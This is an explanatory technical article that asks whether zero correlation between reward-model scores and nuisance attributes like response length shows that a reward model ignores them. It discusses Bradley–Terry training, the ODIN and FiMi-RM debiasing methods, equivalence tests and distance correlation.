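# Does zero correlation between reward and a nuisance attribute show that a reward model ignores it?

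## Reward models, nuisance attributes and what "ignoring" means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of fitting a model's answers to what people want. Because the scores come from people's preferences, they also reflect people's habits, and they often rise with an answer's length, bold type or flattery. Researchers have proposed many corrections, and the usual evidence that one worked is that the correlation between score and trait has dropped to about zero. How much this proves depends on what "ignoring" a trait means for a reward model, which could be any of several things.

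### Learning a score from comparisons

Each training example records a choice by a rater, either a person or another language model, who sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. *Lecture 2*, Lambert's slides for a course on RLHF, gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response explains Rayleigh scattering, while the other offers little beyond "it's basically just physics".

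To get from choices to scores, developers assume a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model every item has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ lets the score $r$ take any value, positive or negative. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, the formula becomes

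$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In this model, the chance that one response is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, each response is preferred half the time. A response that scores 1 higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 higher has an 88% chance. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

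The network itself is usually a language model with one extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. For each pair in the data, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 for a pair with no gap in scores, 0.13 for a gap of 2 in the right direction, and 2.13 for the same gap in the wrong direction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this loss from maximum likelihood, so the scores that minimise it make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

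Since only gaps matter, comparisons cannot settle the level of the scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, makes the point for a single set of items, where adding one constant to every score changes no win probability. Reward models have this freedom once for every prompt, because raters compare responses to the same prompt and never across prompts. Let $f$ be any function of the prompt alone and put $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Then

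$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + f(x) - r(x,y_2) - f(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

so $r$ and $r'$ predict exactly the same preferences. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, count two such reward functions as equivalent.

A score of 4 for an answer about tax law and 2 for a poem therefore does not mean the tax answer is better than the poem. This matters for audits. Adding 10 to every score on essay prompts changes no preferences, but it generally raises the correlation between score and length across all prompts, because essays are long.

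### What the scores are for

The simplest use is best-of-n selection: sample $n$ responses to a prompt, score them all and keep the highest. Developers also collect the winners as training data for the next model, a practice known as rejection sampling. In reinforcement learning the scores act on the language model more directly. The model in training, called the policy and written $\pi$, generates responses, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Rafailov and colleagues give the standard objective:

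$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from it, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The best possible policy under this objective is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

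where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding $f(x)$ to the score multiplies both the exponential and $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so the per-prompt constant drops out here too.

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores within a prompt, while reinforcement learning also depends on their size. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every score by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. Small score differences can therefore have large effects on the policy. If padding an answer adds half a point to its score and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy raises the odds of the padded version over the plain one by a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 148.

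### Length, the standard nuisance attribute

A nuisance attribute is a measurable trait of a response that should not by itself change the score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) works with attributes that a few lines of code can count: characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that produce bold type. Other attributes, such as flattery, are harder to count. Researchers have studied length the most, and debiasing methods such as ODIN, a reward model with a separate output for length, target it.

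Raters have a taste for long answers that their instructions do not ask for. The Bradley–Terry model has no way of separating that taste from their judgement. Suppose the log-odds that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ are the difference in quality plus a bonus for length,

$$\big[q(y_1) - q(y_2)\big] + \lambda\big[\ell(y_1) - \ell(y_2)\big].$$

The score $r = q + \lambda \ell$ then reproduces the rater's choices perfectly, and more data of the same kind will only make the estimate of $\lambda$ more precise. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves the general version. Bradley–Terry scores can represent a set of log-odds if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. A systematic default, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers, can meet that condition as well as considered judgement can. A good fit to the preference data is therefore no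 evidence that the score measures quality.

In early work, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way To Go* that the longer answer won only 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the comparisons in three preference datasets, yet reward models trained on them gave scores that correlated strongly with length. A reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from reinforcement learning. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 outputs and also found that scores rose with length, but judged that helpful information did not increase to match.

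The 56-to-44 lean in the data seems to produce such a strong pattern in the model partly because length is easy to learn. When Singhal and colleagues sorted the training pairs by the model's confidence, the longer answer had won in the overwhelming majority of pairs the model got confidently right, and the shorter answer had won in most of the pairs it got confidently wrong.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found a length bias in all of them, but not always in the same direction. An older model favoured verbose answers, while several recent models penalised them. The developers of those recent models had curated the training data against verbosity. Debiasing that leaves a model penalising what it used to reward is called overcorrection.

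A preference for length is not always a fault. Someone who asks for the side effects of a drug is worse off with a list that stops halfway, so raters are right to prefer the full list. Singhal and colleagues make the same point about their own data, and Lamparth and colleagues treat length as partly informative about quality, since a comprehensive answer needs room. The words "by itself" matter in the definition because a reward model may properly score the full list higher for what the extra lines contain, but should not score the same list higher for an added paragraph of pleasantries. Fein and colleagues therefore reject "global length neutrality" as a goal and ask only that length not affect the reward when the correctness of the answer stays fixed.

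### Two correlation coefficients

An audit runs the reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses, the audit data, and records for each response $i$ its score $s_i$ and its attribute value $a_i$, for instance the number of words. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points $(a_i, s_i)$ follow a straight line:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}},$$

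with $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ the averages. It runs from $-1$, a perfect falling line, to $1$, a perfect rising one. The figures behind the 2023 finding on length are of this kind: Singhal and colleagues computed the coefficient within sets of eight generated responses and got averages of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on the three datasets.

The Spearman correlation asks only whether the two quantities rise together, along a line or otherwise. It replaces every value by its rank and takes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. With $n$ responses and no ties this simplifies to

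$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of response $i$. Four responses of 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 words with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a Spearman correlation of exactly 1, because the order agrees throughout. Their Pearson correlation is 0.89, since the long fourth answer sits off the line.

Both coefficients depend on the responses as well as the reward model, so the same model can have different correlations on different audit data. Lamparth and colleagues make this point about a quantity closely related to the Pearson coefficient, the weight an attribute receives in the best linear approximation to the score. They add that shifting the scores by a per-prompt constant changes this weight but not the optimal policy.

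### Four statements about score and attribute

Let $S$ be the score of a response drawn from the audit data, $A$ its attribute and $Q$ its quality, meaning whatever the reward model should measure. In the last row of the table, $y_a$ is the response $y$ as it would read if its attribute were $a$ and all else stayed the same.

| Statement | In symbols | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero correlation | $\rho(S, A) = 0$ | One summary number for the audit data |
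| Independence | $P(S \le s \mid A = a) = P(S \le s)$ for all $s$, $a$ | The whole spread of scores at each value of the attribute |
| Independence given quality | $P(S \le s \mid A = a, Q = q) = P(S \le s \mid Q = q)$ for all $s$, $a$, $q$ | The spread of scores among equally good responses |
| Invariance | $r(x, y_a) = r(x, y_{a'})$ for all $a$, $a'$ | Each single response and its altered versions |

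Here, a reward model "ignores" an attribute if its score is invariant to that attribute. This sense matters because a policy in training tries out different responses to the same prompt, and if a longer version of an answer scores higher for its length alone, training will push towards the longer version. The policy can exploit changes in score that follow changes in the response, and invariance is the only row of the table about such changes. Invariance also fits what preferences can determine, since both sides of the equation concern the same prompt and the constant $f(x)$ cancels. Exact equality is an ideal, but most developers could accept a difference of 0.1, which would move a tied comparison from 50% to 52.5%.

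Zero correlation does not entail invariance or independence, although independence does entail zero correlation, both Pearson and Spearman. A model can also satisfy independence without satisfying independence given quality, and vice versa. An invariant score may still correlate with length if better answers happen to be longer.

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) worked out how the conditions relate for text classifiers in general. In one of their examples, a model predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes its prediction, although the sentiment should not matter. They define invariance much as the table does, then work out what it implies for ordinary data, which never include the altered version of a review. In some causal structures, an invariant predictor must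 be independent of the attribute, and in others it must be independent of the attribute given the true label. These two requirements are generally incompatible, so an auditor who chooses one as the test is making an assumption about the causal structure behind the data.

Even the right independence condition can only rule out invariance, not prove it. Veitch and colleagues call their conditions "necessary but not sufficient" for invariance. Invariance requires that changing the attribute leave each response's score unchanged, but independence only constrains the distribution of scores, which can stay the same while individual scores change. Causes missing from the assumed causal structure, or attribute values missing from the data, can also hide a real effect.

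Checking invariance directly means producing $y_a$, which is awkward for length because adding two hundred words to an answer always adds something else too. Fein and colleagues had a language model make correct solutions to school mathematics problems more verbose, which raised their average length from 171 words to 477. Correctness was held fixed, but tone and clarity could change. Attributes also constrain one another. For example, Lamparth and colleagues observe that the length of a response limits how many exclamation marks it can contain.

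## How debiasing studies use correlation, and what the number licenses

Of these four statements, debiasing studies mostly test zero correlation. ODIN, built in 2024 by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, is a good example because its developers used the correlation coefficient both as a training target and as evidence that the training had worked.

### ODIN's two heads

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, had the reward model's last layer produce two numbers instead of one, a quality reward $r^Q$ and a length reward $r^L$. Training applies the usual Bradley–Terry loss to their sum, so the two heads must predict the raters' choices together. A second loss divides the work between them:

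$$\big|\rho(r^Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r^L, \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. The lowest possible value is $-1$, which requires a length head that tracks length perfectly and a quality head with no correlation at all. Once training ends, the length head has done its job. Developers discard it and give the policy only $r^Q$.

The algorithm computes these correlations within each minibatch, the 128 examples it processes in one step. The full loss has one correlation term for the chosen responses and another for the rejected ones, so each correlation mostly covers answers to different prompts.

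A third term, $|W_Q W_L^{\top}|$, penalises overlap between the two heads' weight vectors, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, and is zero when they are perpendicular. Setting $W_Q$ to zero would also satisfy both penalties, but the quality head would then give every answer the same score, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights to prevent this. *CoLD* (2025), which uses similar penalties on models that score single steps of mathematical reasoning, warns that correlation constraints alone "may lead to degenerate solutions". It adds a loss for telling correct steps from incorrect ones to address this.

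Chen and colleagues trained on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs.

| Reward model | Pearson correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy where raters preferred the longer answer | Accuracy where raters preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
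| Ordinary | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the perpendicularity term | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Rank correlations also fell below 0.01, although training targeted only the Pearson coefficient. Since accuracy hardly dropped, Chen and colleagues conclude that the quality head makes better use of the content.

The last two columns show that ODIN still picked the shorter answer less than half the time when raters preferred it. Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so these accuracies imply that the quality head picks the longer answer in about 73% of pairs ($0.66 \times 0.824 + 0.34 \times 0.546$), compared with 78% for the ordinary model. The quality head therefore clearly leans towards longer answers despite the correlation of −0.03. Some of this lean may be justified if longer answers in this dataset tend to be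 better. The correlation probably doesn't reflect the lean because it pools answers to different prompts, while each pair compares two answers to the same prompt.

### Win score against length

Chen and colleagues regard the resulting policy as the best test of a reward model. They trained policies from Vicuna-7B, a small open model, with two reinforcement learning algorithms and many settings. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 300 open-ended prompts, which gave a win score:

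$$50 + 100 \times \frac{n_{\text{win}} - n_{\text{lose}}}{n}.$$

A policy with 120 wins, 60 losses and 120 ties scores 70, and one with equal wins and losses scores 50.

GPT-4 itself favours long answers, so a high win score could just reflect padding. Chen and colleagues therefore plotted each policy's win score against its average length and compared the best score each method reached at each length. From 210 tokens upwards, ODIN's best scores were higher than the ordinary reward model's with both algorithms, even though the ordinary model's runs included length penalties and had a larger computing budget. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN policies when they compared answers from policies of similar average length.

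This is stronger evidence that ODIN helped than the correlation is, because it concerns what policies do. It is still not evidence of invariance, since a reward model can favor length somewhat and still train a better policy than a model that favors it more. The plots also hold only length fixed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed thirty debiasing works and place ODIN among twelve that improved the policy but did not measure the other traits needed to tell whether the bias had moved elsewhere.

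### Later results with ODIN

Other groups have since retrained ODIN, with mixed results. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used it to label training pairs for a policy based on Gemma-2-9b-it. After a statistical correction for length, this policy's win rate against GPT-4 was 48.3%, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained using an ordinary reward model. Without the correction, the rates were 37.1% for the ODIN policy and 41.1% for the ordinary one. The ODIN policy's answers averaged 1,559 characters and the ordinary policy's 2,416, so which policy is judged better depends on how far one trusts the correction.

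Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) were more critical of ODIN in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. They retrained it on WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences between answers to open-ended questions. ODIN's rewards had a Spearman correlation of −0.07 with length, against 0.51 for an ordinary reward model, but its accuracy was lower, at 57.9% against 62.2%. The error rate fell from 64% to 39% where raters had preferred the shorter answer, but rose from 19% to 45% where they had preferred the longer one. Bu and colleagues call this overcorrection, because some questions call for long answers. That is plausible, but the raters' taste for length could also explain part of the drop in accuracy, since a model that ignores length cannot predict choices that raters made because of length.

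When Bu and colleagues trained policies with ODIN and with an ordinary reward model, ODIN's won 28% of the comparisons and lost 31%. As Lamparth and colleagues note, the policies were compared at the same training step, when ODIN's answers averaged 206 tokens and the ordinary model's 261. Chen and colleagues had claimed an advantage only at equal length, so this result does not contradict the original plots. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found small length-corrected gains over an ordinary reward model in all four of their settings.

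ODIN also does not always bring the correlation to zero. With Vicuna-13B as the base model, Bu and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.27 for the ordinary reward model and 0.23 for ODIN. With Llama-3-8B, the correlation fell past zero, from 0.44 for the ordinary model to −0.13 for ODIN.

### The case for correlation

Correlation remains popular for good reasons. An audit needs only scores and word counts, which a developer already has, and the calculation takes seconds. The coefficient is also easy to build into a training loss, as ODIN shows. Quality labels, by contrast, require experts' time and can carry the same biases as the preference data. Rewriting answers requires another language model and a check that only the length changed.

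Correlation also catches the most common failure. A correlation of 0.45 between an ordinary reward model's scores and length is enough to show that something is wrong. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports 0.533 for a standard model on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. Its own method achieved the lowest correlation of those compared, but that was still 0.468. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) follows a protocol close to ODIN's, reporting win rates, the upper edge of the plot, and the relation between length and rank among 50 responses to each prompt.

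Reward models with weaker length correlations have often produced better policies, as in several of the ODIN results above. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) subtracted an estimated length effect from scores the reward model had already assigned, and length-corrected win rates rose in all four configurations they tried. The correction took 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 samples. A developer who wants a better assistant could reasonably consider these gains enough, whether or not the reward model is strictly invariant to length.

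But these results support the debiasing methods more than the use of the coefficient as a test. Liu and colleagues' method, RRM, has no correlation penalty, and its policy reached a length-corrected win rate of 52.5%, above ODIN's 48.3%, with somewhat longer answers. A reward model can also reach zero correlation by becoming less accurate. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. Lamparth and colleagues recount that, on WebGPT, the correlation went from 0.72 to −0.13 while accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Random scores would have a correlation of about zero with any attribute, so the coefficient means little without an accuracy figure.

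Developers may also decorrelate one quantity but deploy another. ArmoRM, a reward model that combines several scores such as helpfulness and correctness, subtracts a multiple of a verbosity score from each one so that the adjusted score has zero Spearman correlation with the verbosity score on a reference dataset. Another network then weights the adjusted scores differently for each prompt. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the final reward may therefore still correlate with verbosity.

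### What a zero licenses

Draw the straight line that best predicts score from length in the audit data. Its slope is

$$\text{slope} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_a},$$

where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_a$ are the standard deviations of the score and the attribute. The line accounts for a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in scores, about 20% for a correlation of 0.45 and 0.25% for one of 0.05. If the correlation is zero, the line is flat, and knowing an answer's length does not improve a straight-line prediction of its score. A zero licenses this statement about the audit data and, without further assumptions, nothing more.

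To see what else is needed for invariance, suppose that the score is

$$s = c + b\,a + u,$$

where $c$ is a constant, $b$ is what one more unit of the attribute adds by itself, and $u$ covers everything else that affects the score. The model ignores the attribute if $b = 0$. But the correlation depends on the covariance,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(s, a) = b\operatorname{Var}(a) + \operatorname{Cov}(u, a),$$

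so a zero correlation only shows that $b = -\operatorname{Cov}(u,a)/\operatorname{Var}(a)$. One may infer that $b$ is about zero, and that the model will ignore the attribute in use, under four conditions:

1. The effect of the attribute is roughly linear. The equation has a single slope for all lengths. If scores rise up to 300 words and fall after that, the best straight line through them can still be flat.
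2. In the audit data, the attribute is unrelated to quality and to any other trait that the model rewards. Otherwise $\operatorname{Cov}(u,a)$ is not zero. Suppose that each extra 100 words usually comes with better content worth 0.3 points. A zero correlation then means that the model deducts 0.3 points per 100 words for the length itself, which is overcorrection.
3. The data do not mix groups in which score and attribute are related differently. A reward model might favour long answers to coding questions and short ones in casual chat, with a correlation of zero overall. A policy trained on both would learn to pad its code explanations and cut its conversation short.
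4. Developers will use the model on similar data. Bu and colleagues' ODIN model had a correlation of −0.07 on WebGPT, but 0.10 on technical questions from Stack Exchange and 0.23 on multi-turn conversations.

Length often violates the second condition, so zero correlation may not even be necessary for a reward model to ignore length. Liu and colleagues call ODIN's decorrelation a "necessary condition" of the conditional independence they want between preference and length, but it is necessary only if length is unrelated to quality. Otherwise, a reward model that ignored length could still produce rewards that correlate with it, and so fail the audit.

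Reinforcement learning makes the fourth condition harder to meet, because it deliberately changes the responses. Fitting a correction to the audit data adds another problem. Subtracting the best-fitting line from the scores guarantees zero correlation on those data, so the model passes that audit by construction, as Lamparth and colleagues observe. Testing on held-out responses, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids this second problem, but the responses still change once a policy starts training.

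### Sampling error and equivalence tests

The measured correlation is also only an estimate of the true correlation. With $n$ independent responses and a true correlation near zero, its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a 95% confidence interval extends about $1.96/\sqrt{n}$ on each side. An estimate of exactly zero from 1,000 responses is compatible with true correlations from about −0.06 to 0.06. With 100 responses, the range is about −0.20 to 0.20.

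Audit responses are rarely independent, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other in both length and score. Suppose that there are $m$ responses per prompt, and that differences between prompts account for a share $k_s$ of the variance in scores and $k_a$ of the variance in length. If score and length are otherwise unrelated, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of roughly

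$$1 + (m-1)\,k_s k_a.$$

For 125 prompts with eight responses each and both shares at one half, the factor is 2.75. The 1,000 responses are then equivalent to about 364 independent ones, and the interval widens to ±0.10. Resampling whole prompts instead of single responses accounts for this without a formula.

Reporting an interval takes little effort. Fein and colleagues give a Spearman correlation of 0.369 with length for one reward model, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.389. After they removed a length direction from the model's internal state, the correlation on the same benchmark rose to 0.441, with an interval from 0.423 to 0.460. The intervals don't overlap, so the rise is probably not due to chance.

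A correlation that does not differ significantly from zero may still not be zero, though people often treat the test result as proof that it is. For example, a correlation of 0.30 in an audit of 30 responses is not significant ($p \approx 0.11$), but the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.60, so the true correlation could easily be as strong as the ordinary reward model's in the ODIN study. Under this test, a developer has a better chance of passing with less data. With 100,000 independent responses, by contrast, a correlation of 0.01 is significant but probably harmless.

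An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before looking at the data, the developer sets a margin $\delta$, the largest acceptable correlation. The test assumes that the true correlation lies outside the margin, and the model passes only if the test rejects both $\rho \le -\delta$ and $\rho \ge \delta$. At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The audit of 30 responses fails for any sensible margin. An estimate of zero from 1,000 independent responses has a 90% interval of ±0.052, so it passes with a margin of 0.10 and narrowly fails with 0.05. To have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.05 when the true correlation is zero, a developer needs about 3,400 independent responses.

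The margin should depend on the consequences for the policy, and the slope formula can be used to set it. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a correlation of 0.05 means a change of 0.1 points for each standard deviation of length, which barely moves a tied comparison. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the same correlation means a change of half a point, which matters a great deal when $\beta$ is small. However, neither a good margin nor a large sample helps if the four conditions fail.

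## Dependence that a correlation coefficient misses

A zero correlation can hide a bias even when quality plays no part and the sample is unlimited. Suppose that an audit contains answers of five lengths in equal numbers. Count length in steps of 100 words from the average, and let the reward model's score be minus the square of the deviation:

| Length deviation | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
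| Score | −4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |

Suppose a reward model gives scores of −4, −1, 0, −1 and −4 to answers whose lengths differ from the average by −200, −100, 0, 100 and 200 words. Length completely determines the score, but the Pearson correlation is zero because multiplying each deviation, in hundreds of words, by its score gives 8, 1, 0, −1 and −8, which add up to zero. The Spearman correlation is also zero, because the ranks of the scores (1.5, 3.5, 5, 3.5 and 1.5, with ties sharing a rank) have the same symmetry. A policy whose answers are 200 words shorter than average would still gain 3 points from the first 100 words of padding and 1 point from the next 100. The Pearson correlation would have been 0.96 if the audit had covered only the three shorter lengths, and −0.96 if it had covered only the three longer ones.

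A bias can also affect only the spread of the scores. Suppose half of the answers are short and always score 0, while the other half are long and score +1 or −1 with equal chance. The mean score is 0 at both lengths, both correlations are zero, and a long answer beats a short one half the time.

However, best-of-n selection keeps only the highest-scoring answer, and only long answers can score +1. A quarter of all answers score +1, so the chance that at least one of eight does is $1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.90$. Best-of-8 selection therefore picks a long answer about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for two samples, 69% for four and 99% for sixteen. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. With $\beta = 0.5$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is 3.76 for long answers and 1 for short ones, so the optimal policy gives long answers 79% of the time.

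This is a fault if the spread arises because the reward model scores long answers more erratically, since selection then mostly picks answers that scored high by chance. If the long answers that score +1 really are better, selection is working as intended.

### FiMi-RM and the shape of length bias

Zhao and colleagues, who retested ODIN, also designed FiMi-RM, a method for biases that a straight line cannot describe. They first train an ordinary reward model on 30,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, without correcting for any length bias it learns from the data. Then they train a second network, the fitting network, to predict the reward from length alone. It turns the number of tokens $\ell$ into 32 sine and cosine values, passes them through two small blocks of layers and returns a predicted reward $f(\ell)$. The fitting network has about 6,400 parameters,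 while the reward models have 7 or 9 billion.

The fitting network $f$ is trained to maximise $|\rho(r, f(\ell))|$, the absolute Pearson correlation between the actual reward and the reward predicted from length. Because $f$ can be nonlinear, it can capture relationships that are not straight lines. The mean reward at each length correlates with the reward at least as strongly as any other function of length does, so a well-trained $f$ should follow that mean. If even the best $f$ has a correlation of zero, the mean reward is the same at every length. In the example with the squared deviations, $f(a) = -a^2$ would have a correlation of 1, but in the example with the +1 and −1 scores, no $f$ would do better than zero.

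In the last stage, the reward model trains on the Bradley–Terry loss plus the penalty $|\rho(r, f(\ell))|$, with $f$ held fixed. As the reward model changes, $f$ becomes out of date, because scores can be uncorrelated with the old curve and still follow a new one. Training therefore alternates between the two networks, with eight steps for each.

Before debiasing, the fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened or, in some cases, fell slightly. A linear correction handles such a curve badly. Suppose lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 200 tokens, and the score rises by 2 points over the first 100 tokens and then stays level. The best-fitting straight line rises by 1 point per 100 tokens. Subtracting it leaves a score that rises by 1 point over the first 100 tokens and falls by 1 point over the next 100. This corrected score has zero Pearson and Spearman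 correlation with length. But padding a short answer still raises its score by half as much as before, and lengthening an answer beyond 100 tokens now lowers its score, which it didn't do in the original model.

The fitted curve shows how scores vary with length, but length itself may not cause that variation. Very short answers may be worse for other reasons, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether human preferences are uncorrelated with length. They also plot the mean score in 25-token bins, and FiMi-RM's line looks flatter than those of ODIN and the ordinary model. The plots have no scale for the reward because scores from different reward models are not comparable. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation would have allowed a numerical comparison.

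The policies also improved. GPT-4 compared the answers chosen by best-of-8 selection with the starting model's answers, and the win rates below are corrected for length.

| Base model | Ordinary reward model | ODIN | FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.3% | 71.4% | 72.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | 62.9% | 63.5% | 66.7% |

It is less clear how much of this is due to the curve. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the fitting network with a straight line on Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate was still 71.7%, so roughly three quarters of the gain over the ordinary model remained without a curve. A polynomial gave 67.1%, which was worse than no correction. Without the alternating updates, the rate was 71.2%. Differences of about a point could easily be noise. The gain was larger in reinforcement learning, where the win rate rose from 58.8% to 67.4% while the average answer shrank from 1,285 characters to 999.

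### The accuracy gap

As their other evidence, Zhao and colleagues report accuracy on about 5,000 test comparisons, split by whether the raters preferred the longer or the shorter answer.

| Base model | Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Raters preferred the longer answer | Raters preferred the shorter answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 23.8 |
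| | ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 19.1 |
| | FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 7.9 |
| Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 33.2 |
| | ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 20.1 |
| | FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 2.7 |

ODIN removed only part of the gap, and FiMi-RM removed most of it, with little change in overall accuracy. Zhao and colleagues reasonably argue that the lower accuracy on pairs where raters preferred the longer answer is not a real loss, because a model that ranked answers by length alone would score 100% on those pairs. The gap is useful for spotting a strong bias, but a model that ignores length can still have a nonzero gap.

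One reason is that the raters have biases too. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of the pairs, and raters always pick the better answer except in 16% of the pairs where the shorter one is better. They then prefer the longer answer in 58% of pairs, as in this dataset. A reward model that ignored length and always identified the better answer would agree with the raters in 86% of the pairs where they prefer the longer answer and in 100% of the rest, a gap of −14 points.

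Real differences in quality can push the gap the other way. Suppose the raters are always right and the longer answer's advantage in quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the longer answer is again better in 58% of pairs. A reward model that ignores length and estimates this advantage with a random error of standard deviation 1 will be right in 77% of the pairs where the longer answer is better and 73% of the pairs where the shorter one is. The gap arises because longer answers tend to win by wider margins.

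FiMi-RM's gap of 2.7 points on Gemma2-9B is therefore compatible with a slight length bias, no bias or some overcorrection. The accuracies imply that FiMi-RM picks the longer answer in about 57% of pairs with Qwen2.5-7B and 54% with Gemma2-9B, compared with 65% and 69% for the ordinary models. FiMi-RM's rates are close to the raters' own 58%, but nobody knows how often the longer answer in this dataset is actually better. A difference in spread like the one in the second example, where short and long answers win equally often, also would not show up in the gap.

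### Measures of nonlinear dependence

The simplest improvement on a correlation coefficient is a plot of mean scores by length, like Zhao and colleagues' 25-token bins. If the true mean is the same in every bin, the mean score doesn't vary with length at that resolution, but the spread still may. Plotting the standard deviation or the 10th and 90th percentiles in each bin would show differences in spread. The main difficulty is choosing the bin width. Wide bins average out bends in the curve, and narrow ones are noisy. With 100 responses in a bin, the standard error of the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation of the scores. An auditor who tests twelve independent bins at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

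Other measures are zero only if score and length are fully independent. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, introduced distance correlation, which asks whether responses that differ in length also differ in score. For responses $k$ and $l$, take the distance in length $d_{kl} = |a_k - a_l|$ and centre it by subtracting the averages of its row and column and adding back the overall average:

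$$A_{kl} = d_{kl} - \bar d_{k\cdot} - \bar d_{\cdot l} + \bar d_{\cdot\cdot}.$$

Do the same with the scores to get $B_{kl}$. The distance correlation $\mathcal{R}$ is then given by

$$\mathcal{R}^2 = \frac{\sum_{k,l} A_{kl}B_{kl}}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l} A_{kl}^2\;\sum_{k,l} B_{kl}^2}}.$$

Distance correlation runs from 0 to 1. Its population value is zero if and only if the two quantities are independent, provided both have finite means. *Brownian distance covariance* (2010) shows that the numerator of distance correlation, called distance covariance, is equivalent to the covariance of the two quantities after each is passed through a random, jagged function. Replacing the random functions with the identity gives the absolute value of Pearson's correlation.

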